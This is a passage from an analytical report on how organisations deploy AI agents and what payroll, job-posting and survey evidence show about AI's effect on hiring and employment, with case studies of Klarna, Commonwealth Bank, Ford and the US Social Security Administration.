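Gradual deployment adds to the evidence. If supervisors check a random sample of sixty live refunds each week and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% after one week, but only about 1% after five. They have to restart the count when the model or its instructions change, which may be one reason so many companies in Lu and colleagues' survey doubted that updates helped.

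### Interviews with Anthropic's customers

The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* had already decided to build an agent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) is about how whole companies adopt AI and what gets in the way. Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude and recorded almost 300 uses. The companies included manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. Anthropic chose them to cover a wide range of businesses rather than to represent the economy, as Faisal notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026).

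Anthropic also sells the product it asked about, so the people it interviewed may have been polite. Its customer interviews also could not include companies that had cancelled their contracts. The unflattering findings are therefore more convincing than the flattering ones.

Some uses of AI came from management and others from employees. Management can change a whole process, for instance by creating new roles or changing how people approve work. An operations director at a hotel services company told the interviewers that an individual has no authority to do this. But managers can also automate work without finding out whether anyone wants the result. According to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of the interviews, one law firm's central team built automations that the intended users hardly used.

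Employees usually started from a particular problem or from the price of existing software. One team built a deal-tracking tool to replace a product that cost $10,000 a year. Another rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but wrote software to monitor filtration rates. The inspector learned from Claude that the programming language was called Python.

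Somebody then has to maintain these tools. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment tracker this way but dropped the idea after working out the cost.

The two articles together give the following results for the uses of AI:

| Result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| Higher output or better quality | About 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Direct benefit to employees | 7% |
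| No business value so far | About 19% |

The four figures are probably shares of all the uses, because they add up to exactly 100%, although 虎嗅网 describes the first three as shares of the uses with a clear benefit. In about a quarter of the uses without business value, checking the output took all the time AI had saved. This is the break-even problem from the cost models, which these companies discovered after deployment.

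Each use counts equally in these shares, whether it is a tool for making slides or a rebuilt department. The shares are also based on what interviewees reported, not on financial accounts or measured hours.

The uses that brought the most value usually required the most reorganisation, while slide-making assistants and quick data queries brought little. AI Founders concludes that companies should spend money on rebuilding workflows instead of on more licences. The interviews only weakly support that advice. Companies are unlikely to reorganise a department around a use that looks worthless from the start, so they may have reorganised because they already expected large gains. The conclusion is also convenient for a supplier, because it attributes the remaining problem to the customer's organisation rather than to the model.

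The obstacles that interviewees mentioned most often concern people's time and consent. AI Founders reports these counts, which the news site The Decoder took from Anthropic's chart:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

A better model won't necessarily remove the first obstacle. Each output may need less checking if the model makes fewer errors, but people will ask for more output if it is also faster. Anthropic has met the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

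The work of checking AI output often falls on someone other than the person who uses AI. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenade" for a long AI-generated document that an enthusiastic user sends to colleagues, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT department. The document takes seconds to send and perhaps a quarter of an hour to understand. A company that measures only the sender's time will record a gain because it leaves out the time colleagues spend reading.

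Staff resistance stopped some automations that worked and would have scored well on a capability test. The Taiwanese newspaper article *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (自由時報, 2026) reports that several companies shelved such systems because employees objected, the work was unevenly shared afterwards, or the company had not prepared for the change. One law firm went back to its old process.

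Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. 虎嗅网 reports that two thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, nine had cut outsourced work in fields such as software development and customer service, and only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. A manager who hires less in a weak year may sincerely believe AI is the reason, so it isn't possible to separate AI's effect from that of sales or interest rates using these answers.

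### Adoption outside AI companies' customer lists

Surveys of firms in general give a more modest picture. For *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives at representative samples of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

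An industry survey from about the same time seems to contradict this. Anthropic and the consultancy Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Eight in ten reported that their investments in agents were already delivering measurable returns.

Both results can be true, because an agent that saves a finance department ten hours a week has a measurable return but won't noticeably change the productivity of a firm with a thousand employees. The surveys also asked different people. Technical leaders often run the projects they are rating, while a chief executive or finance director sees the whole firm's accounts. And if most teams don't compare their agents with the alternative, as Pan and colleagues found, a reported return may be an estimate by the people who proposed the project.

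Executives answered both surveys before most of this year's models came out, so the share of firms that notice an effect has probably risen. But good models alone don't remove the need for people, even at Google DeepMind, which develops some of the strongest models and employs people who know how to use them. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, yet a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

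That figure doesn't show how many hours AI saved, because a developer who gives one instruction and a developer who rewrites half the change may both count towards it. At DeepMind, AI wrote more than half of the code, but by this count it had automated about 12% of the programming. The share of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much programming a company has automated.

### What else decides

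Organisations can't try every model on the market, but public benchmarks help them rule out most models with little effort. The interviewed teams then chose between the strongest models by testing them on their own work. A model that scores badly on every relevant benchmark is probably not worth testing, but a small lead in benchmark scores means little.

Besides its survey, *AlphaEval* presents a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. It tests complete products as well as models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code but 53.5 in Codex. Average scores also varied by field, from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. A company that picked a model from a public ranking would still have to choose a product to run it in, and the ranking might not hold in its own field.

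Whether an organisation then deploys the system depends partly on how quickly it can find out that an output is wrong. Coding agents get feedback within minutes, because a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. The team behind the insurance agent learns of some mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Even in software, automatic tests don't replace human code review, which Chen and Stratton found became the bottleneck.

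Organisations give agents less freedom when errors would do more harm, even though this means giving up some of what the model can do. One interviewed team's agent investigates faults in live online services and writes a report, but leaves the repair to an engineer. Three teams let their agents make changes only in a copy of the system or a simulation. Agents that serve outside customers often have to follow a fixed sequence of actions and wait for a person's approval at critical points.

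Law and access to data can rule out a model before anyone tests it. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of those who answered the question (at most 29 people) had agents that retrieve confidential or sensitive data. Some organisations are not allowed to send such data to an outside company, so they have to run an open model themselves, regardless of how it ranks. Old software is also an obstacle. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, a summary of the survey of technical leaders, lists the main challenges as integration with existing systems (46%), data access and quality (42%) and managing the change (39%).

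Regulation came up only four times in the interviews at Anthropic's customers, but the interviews may understate how much it matters. They excluded companies that the law prevents from using Claude, and people asked how their company uses AI may not mention tasks that a lawyer has already ruled out.

Pressure from management can lead companies to deploy AI without much evidence. Executives told Peck (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026) that most companies have given their workers AI tools without working out what to do next. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* (Cawley, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. At some companies Anthropic interviewed, supervisors used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to question employees about drops in their efficiency.

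Such pressure also makes the results harder to measure. One executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it saved walking their dogs. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A company that relies on what its employees report could therefore underestimate or overestimate the time saved, and it will have more trouble getting honest answers if employees expect to lose their jobs over them.

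## Employment records: who is hired and who is not

Most of the companies Anthropic interviewed believed that AI had reduced their hiring, but they were Anthropic's customers explaining their own decisions. Job postings, payrolls and household surveys cover far more firms and workers but don't show which jobs AI took over, so researchers compare firms or occupations that AI should affect a lot with those it should affect little.

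### Job postings

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 1,784 listed companies, which posted 34.8 million US job advertisements between January 2022 and July 2026. They had no record of how much each company uses agents, so they inferred its exposure to agents from its share price.

Borri and colleagues started with data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 language models. It handles about 2% of the world's tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure use. They call tokens agentic if they belong to a response that ends with the model calling a tool, for example to run code or query a database. The agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. Total use also grew, so the number of agentic tokens rose about 200-fold. Agents account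 for a smaller share of requests than of tokens, because an agent or coding request uses five or six times as many tokens as other requests.

For each company, the researchers then estimated

weekly share return = a + b × growth in agentic tokens + c × market return + error

over 26 weeks. A company has a high b if its shares tend to beat what the market's movement would predict in weeks when agent use grows fast. If b follows a bell curve, about one company in six is at least one standard deviation above the average.

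An increase of one standard deviation in b was associated with 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% over nine months, after adjustment for industry and company characteristics. Borri and colleagues also measured how share prices move with AI use of all kinds. This broader measure no longer predicted postings once they included b.

A declining company might have both an unusual share price and fewer vacancies for reasons unrelated to AI agents. To address this, the researchers fixed each company's b just before the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 and followed its job postings afterwards. Over the next six months, each standard deviation of b was associated with 4.73% lower growth in postings. For a company with the average 334 postings a month, that is about 95 fewer postings out of 2,000. From January 2024 until the release, they found no significant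 difference between companies with high and low b.

The next table compares types of job postings over the same six months, holding the broader AI measure constant. Each figure is the difference in posting growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in b.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior titles and all others | −0.39% | −4.54% | Yes |
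| At least six years' experience and less | +1.49% | −4.87% | Yes |
| Junior titles and all others | −4.97% | −3.69% | No |
| Expects use of AI tools and all others | −0.17% | −5.23% | Weakly |
| Occupations with high and low exposure in the 2023 ratings | −3.38% | −4.62% | No |
| Occupations with high and low observed exposure | −4.25% | −2.21% | No |

Companies with a high b kept advertising for senior people but posted fewer other jobs. The decline isn't specific to beginners, since junior titles make up only about a tenth of postings and did not fall significantly more than the others.

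The last two rows are evidence against the idea that agents are replacing the tasks they can do, because postings should then have fallen more in the occupations with high exposure scores. Borri and colleagues also averaged three such scores, which rate how much of the work AI could do, over each company's postings. After adjustment for industry and company characteristics, none of the three averages significantly predicted posting growth over six or nine months.

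### What a share price measures

A share price depends on the profits investors expect. Investors may expect agents to let an insurer process claims with fewer staff, or to increase a manufacturer's sales of equipment to data centres. Managers follow the same news, and may freeze hiring because they think agents will do the work next year. Job postings would then fall before an agent had replaced anyone, and might recover if the forecast was wrong.

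The pattern across jobs fits this explanation at least as well as it fits substitution. After the release, the estimated decline was 2.80% for jobs in production, transport and moving materials, and 2.67% for sales and office jobs. Language models can't do physical work such as loading lorries, but a company that expects a smaller workforce, or is cutting costs generally, may advertise fewer jobs of every kind. Technology and telecommunications companies, which presumably use agents more than most, showed almost no decline. The estimates for separate groups are imprecise, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

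The exposure measure used for the release also depends on a few unusual months. OpenRouter's agentic tokens rose from 0.6 trillion in April 2025 to 1.5 trillion in May, then fell to 0.8 trillion in June. Companies whose shares did well during the surge could therefore have a high b by coincidence. Share prices were also reacting to US tariff news at the time, and tariffs can affect hiring too. The 2.11% estimate combines many months, so it depends less on that period.

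Some evidence suggests that b captures something about agents. Companies with a b one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their regulatory filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. But a company can mention agents to investors without using them for much.

### Payrolls

Payroll records show who has a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected the whole firm. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

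The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which extends the data to June 2026, reports no evidence of widespread job displacement. But young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This gap had been about 15% in July 2025, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*.

The 19% gap compares the change in young people's employment in the exposed occupations with the change in the less exposed ones. It is not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If young people's employment grew by 10% in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would mean that it fell by about 11% in the exposed ones. If it grew by 25%, it would have grown by about 1% in the exposed ones too. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated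 in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist with their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results early descriptive indicators and list several weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. The results in the new version also depend more on the choice of statistical model after adjustment for each firm's overall hiring. That adjustment matters because a firm that employs many young programmers may be hiring fewer people of every kind.

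In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements by how far they consist of execution, such as writing code or drafting a report, rather than judging whether work is correct. White-collar jobs heavy in execution grew more slowly in every period Gan examined since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. Because language models are good at producing first drafts, a study that began in 2022 could easily attribute this older trend to AI.

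Remote work is a rival explanation, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that involve text and computers. Gan describes a study by Lambert and Schindler (2026) that included exposure to AI and exposure to remote work in the same analysis of hiring. The estimated effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, but their gap persisted. When two characteristics nearly always occur together, small differences in data and method can determine which one appears to have the effect, so data on more workers of the same kind would be hard-pressed to settle the disagreement.

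Comparing firms avoids part of the problem. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose work Gan also summarises, used the résumés of about 65 million US workers to study firms that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into the firms' work. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring, while the trend in senior employment did not change. This links the fall to firms that were adopting AI, but those firms chose to adopt it and may have been reorganising or saving money for other reasons.

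The evidence on pay is also mixed. In the ADP data, employers adjusted employment and not base pay, and Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised wages. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an investment firm's study of 321 occupations, found 6.7% lower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Occupations count as highly exposed in this study if their score from Anthropic's usage data is at least 0.5. Even data entry keyers score only 0.67 on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, so the highly exposed group is probably small, and a few unusual occupations could influence the result.

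### Household surveys

Firms' records can't show what happens to people they don't hire. The US government's Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, collects data from households instead. In March 2026, Anthropic used it to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers in the most exposed occupations with unemployment among the 30% whose occupations had no observed exposure. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, unemployment had risen very slightly in the exposed group relative to the other, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

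The survey could have detected a relative increase in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would have shown a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, similar to the doubling of overall unemployment in the recession of 2007 to 2009. But about 160 million people work in the United States, so the exposed quarter is about 40 million people, and one percentage point of that is 400,000. AI could therefore have put a few hundred thousand people out of work without changing the result.

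Anthropic also examined the share of people aged 22 to 25 who start a new job each month. The rate of entry into unexposed occupations stayed at 2%, while the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. This drop is barely statistically significant, and Anthropic found no such fall among older workers. Surveys are also less reliable for job changes than for whether someone has a job.

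An update in July used newer data and again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Peter McCrory, who holds that position, also noted that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened over the past year. McCrory's conclusion is hard to dismiss as the company's usual message, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

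Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked instead at whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast, as it should if AI were restructuring the economy. In October 2025 they found that the changes so far had been unremarkable.

The summer of 2026 was a harder test, because by then far more employers used AI and a new class of graduates was looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that graduates' unemployment from June to August did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so they repeated the analysis including those who say they want a job. This raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase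 in 2026. They did find some evidence that graduates' unemployment was higher where more of the work can be done remotely, so AI's effects are hard to separate from those of remote work here too.

### Anthropic's own staff

At Anthropic, which uses agents for almost everything, junior people have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires since early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to company records reported in 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

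But Anthropic also tripled in size within a year. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, a department of 100 people with 21 juniors would have grown to 300 with 42, doubling the number of juniors while their share fell by a third. Promotions also reduce the junior share of staff, though not the junior share of hires. The figures therefore show that Anthropic changed whom it hires as it grew, not that it employs fewer people.

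Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio doesn't measure the agents' share of the work. About 80% of the time in interactive sessions passes while the agent waits for a person to respond, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). One engineer can leave ten agents waiting, and an hour of agent work may produce something nobody needs. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

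Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Employees now spend about 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. This resembles the O-ring model, in which automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. It may also explain the preference for experienced staff, since someone has to decide what the agents should do and notice when they go wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, attributed this preference to greater "returns on intuition".

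The report compares 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and finds that adopters added much more code after they began using them. Engineers later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random, so an engineer may have started using agents at the beginning of a project that needed a lot of new code.

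Hiring at other employers may not change in the same way. Anthropic has its own models, a lot of money and many experienced applicants, so it could have hired fewer juniors even without agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers have also questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing because it appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company that sells agents benefits if investors believe agents do the work of many employees.

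If other companies do hire fewer juniors, some of the harm may take years to appear. Gan's model assumes that people learn to judge work by first doing it themselves. When a company stops hiring beginners, its number of experienced reviewers falls only once the beginners it didn't hire would have become senior. Too little time has passed to test this prediction.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so a count of layoffs doesn't measure AI's overall effect on employment.

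The count depends on the reasons companies choose to give. A chief executive who blames AI for job cuts appears to be modernising the company rather than struggling with falling sales or earlier mistakes. Former employees of the payments company Block said its layoffs were simply a correction for hiring too many people during the pandemic, Futurism reports. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because it would anger their staff or customers. The count could therefore be too high or too low, and it leaves out vacancies that companies decided not to fill.

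SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer 2026 survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Among 160 million workers, that would be almost five million people. With a sample of this size, the true share could be as low as 2%, which would still be over three million people, or about 15 times Goldman's count. About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

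Neither employees nor executives are in a good position to know which job losses are due to AI. An employee who loses a job after the company introduces an agent may blame the agent, even if the company would have cut the job anyway. An executive who announces a thousand layoffs may not know which of those jobs an agent can do.

### How hiring can fall without higher unemployment

Suppose four of the kitchen shop's twenty employees leave each year, and the shop normally replaces them all. After an agent takes over the parcel queries, the shop replaces only two. Its job postings have fallen by half and its support staff by 10%, but it hasn't laid anyone off. The two people it would have hired may take jobs in a warehouse, stay in the jobs they have, or go back to college. If one of them has never had a job and is still looking, the survey counts that person as unemployed but records no previous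 occupation. The person therefore isn't included in unemployment for customer service.

By the same arithmetic, a fall in postings hardly affects total employment at first. If a company replaces a fifth of its staff each year, hiring 4.73% fewer people would reduce its workforce by only about 1% in that year. Chen and Stratton could not rule out a decline of up to 2.9% at firms with coding agents, so a 1% drop would be consistent with their findings. Young people would notice the change much sooner, because they are more likely to be looking for a first job.

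Growth can also hide substitution. Hampole and colleagues (cited by Borri and colleagues) found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but firms that adopt it offset much of this reduction by growing and moving people to other tasks.

Postings, payrolls, résumés and surveys are therefore compatible. Together they make it likely that fewer young people have been entering exposed occupations, and unlikely that AI had caused mass unemployment by the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence that AI caused the fall in hiring. Any general slowdown also affects newcomers first, because employers can leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone. Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations is supposed to control for such causes, but these occupations also differ in education, remote work and older trends.

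### The decision behind an unfilled vacancy

Even if AI did cause the fall, the records would not show whether employers were responding to what AI can do. A payroll file contains dates, pay and job titles, but not whether the manager who left a post empty had tested an agent on the work, seen benchmark scores, or been told to save money. Researchers therefore have to use proxies. Exposure scores describe what AI might do in an occupation, share prices reflect what investors expect, and the release of Claude Code 2.0 marks the date when a better agent became available to everyone.

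Anthropic's study comes closest, because the company has records of both its employees' use of agents and its own hiring. But a manager's statement that AI led to fewer hires doesn't show which tasks the manager was thinking of or how well an agent had done them.

Employers could record this themselves. When the kitchen shop decides not to replace someone who leaves, it could note which tasks the agent will take over, how the agent scored on the shop's own test cases, and how much checking its work needs. Researchers with such notes from several hundred firms could see whether firms with better test results later employ fewer people, or whether firms with the same results make opposite decisions depending on their sales.

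## Case reports: deployments reversed or regretted

Companies that reverse a decision sometimes explain publicly what they had relied on. Their accounts can show how a measurement misled the people who used it, and what it left out. This information is missing from payroll records, which don't show why a manager left a post empty.

### Klarna's chat assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reports the company's results after one month. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's service chats. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna said the assistant did the equivalent work of 700 full-time employees.

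These measures were broader than the later criticism suggests, because Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. But the figures were averages from a single month. The assistant's chats may have been shorter because it handled mostly simple questions, which employees might have answered just as fast. Repeat inquiries may also have fallen because some customers gave up, not because their problems were solved.

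The figure of 700 employees is hard to reconcile with the time saved. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 2,600 people working 160 hours each. For 700 people to do the work, each conversation can have taken only about three minutes of an employee's time. Both figures can be right if staff handled several chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included time in a queue. In that case, most of the nine minutes saved was the customer's waiting time, and Klarna saved much less on wages per chat than the comparison suggests.

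In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* describes a pilot of remote, "Uber-type" work that would eventually replace the company's outsourced staff, and a promise that customers could always reach a person.

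Klarna only partly reversed course. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring these freelancers, and that it expected its workforce to keep shrinking.

Siemiatkowski's verdict is also hard to reconcile with the equal customer satisfaction in the first month. Quality may have fallen later, or customers with harder problems may have been less satisfied but too few to lower the average much. Alibaba's trial is some evidence that speed can be a misleading measure of quality, since the chats its AI agent finished alone were much shorter but got lower ratings.

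### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank claimed the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying the bank was automating simple queries.

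But staff said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer the phone, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank restored the roles. It conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises an Australian Financial Review report. In a statement printed in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank apologised and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave.

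The bank's figure and the union's could both have been accurate. The bot may have answered 2,000 calls a week that would otherwise have reached an employee, while the number of other calls grew by more than that. The bank's need for staff depends on the calls left for employees, which the 2,000 figure doesn't measure.

Even a real fall of 2,000 calls a week would hardly have justified 45 redundancies. If the roles were full-time, at 38 hours a week, they provided 1,710 hours of work a week, and the lost calls would have had to average 51 minutes each to account for that time. At ten minutes per call, including notes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the work of about nine employees. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting 45 jobs.

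Automating the simple queries makes a count of calls still more misleading, because the calls that remain are longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a call centre receives 8,000 simple calls a week, each taking four minutes, and 2,000 difficult ones, each taking twenty. A bot that answers 5,000 of the simple calls handles half of all calls but saves only 28% of the staff's call time. The average call that staff answer rises from about seven minutes to more than ten. If the centre halves its staff, callers with difficult problems will wait much longer.

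Handing easy cases to AI does not necessarily cause such harm if the staff stay. In Alibaba's trial, ratings rose slightly in the chats that people still handled.

### Ford's automated quality checks

In June 2026 Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had increasingly relied on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* reports that Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, admitted Ford had mistakenly thought it could introduce AI, feed it the design requirements and get a high-quality product. He also conceded that the company had paid too little attention to the experience of engineers who had worked through many product cycles. Presumably much of what these engineers knew about how parts fail was not in the written requirements.

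Ford responded by hiring people and keeping the software. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford recruited 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. They hold compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram AI tools that were not working. Ford still uses an AI vision system in 33 plants to inspect hoses and electrical connections. When it finds a fault, it alerts an operator, who corrects the fault before the part moves down the line.

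Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, wrote that Ford had laid off the engineers in favor of AI, but none of the executives' quoted remarks confirm this. According to Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, experienced workers left before they could pass their knowledge on to the systems meant to replace them, and Poon was vague about why they left. The 350 engineers also include people Ford promoted or hired for the first time.

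The Ford case is therefore weak evidence about layoffs caused by AI, but it illustrates what a company loses when the people who could take the work back have left. Without engineers who can recognise the fault, an automated check can be wrong for years before anyone notices. Ford could still hire experienced engineers, but this may become harder if companies train fewer beginners.

The evidence that the veterans solved the problem is also incomplete. Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 quality survey by the research company JD Power, but the survey covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America and expects about $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year. Kumar Galhotra, its chief operating officer, says recalls are a lagging indicator and expects them to fall as newer vehicles replace older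 ones. He may be right, but the survey doesn't follow vehicles long enough to confirm it.

### A telephone service that held up

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, moved its national telephone line to a new platform in August 2024. A chatbot on the platform answers 74 frequently asked questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures on waiting times and asked its inspector general to audit them. The inspector general's report, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), found that the figures were accurate and that service had improved.

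In the year to September 2025, the agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than in the year before. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000. Subtracting the automated calls leaves about 33 million callers served by employees, down from about 38 million a year earlier, so automation accounts for the whole increase. The earlier year's figures are less certain, because they come from a different telephone system and the auditors did not check them.

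The audit also reports several measures of wait times. Calls peaked early in 2025, after Congress changed the benefits of more than three million people.

| Measure | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait of callers who stayed on hold | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
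| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

All four measures improved over the year, but the first is far lower than the second because of how the agency calculates it. A caller who accepts a callback counts as having waited zero minutes. The agency can therefore lower its average speed of answer by persuading more people to accept callbacks, even if nobody talks to an employee any sooner.

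In June 2025 the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes, about the same as in October, so service appeared unchanged. But people who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, 13 minutes longer than in October, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" as if they meant the same thing.

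The largest improvement after June coincided with an increase in staff answering phones. The number of employees available for the national line had fallen from about 4,700 to just over 4,000. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, which brought the total above its original level, and the average speed of answer dropped to 7.5 minutes. On those days, these employees did not serve visitors at their own offices. Managers reported no major problems at the offices, but the auditors did not examine the effect on them.

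It is also less clear whether the automated calls solved people's problems. In a survey offered after calls, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue at first contact. However, the survey excluded about half of the callers served, because only people who spoke to an employee could take it. Another 25 million calls ended without any service, and the average waiting times leave these out.

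The agency has since described its results in ways that obscure how much automation contributed. SSA (2026) credits technology with helping resolve 90% of calls through self-service or callbacks, although an employee still does the work in a callback. In June 2026 Bisignano told Congress that the average wait had fallen below five minutes in May. Democratic lawmakers, policy experts and consumer groups questioned this testimony, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*.

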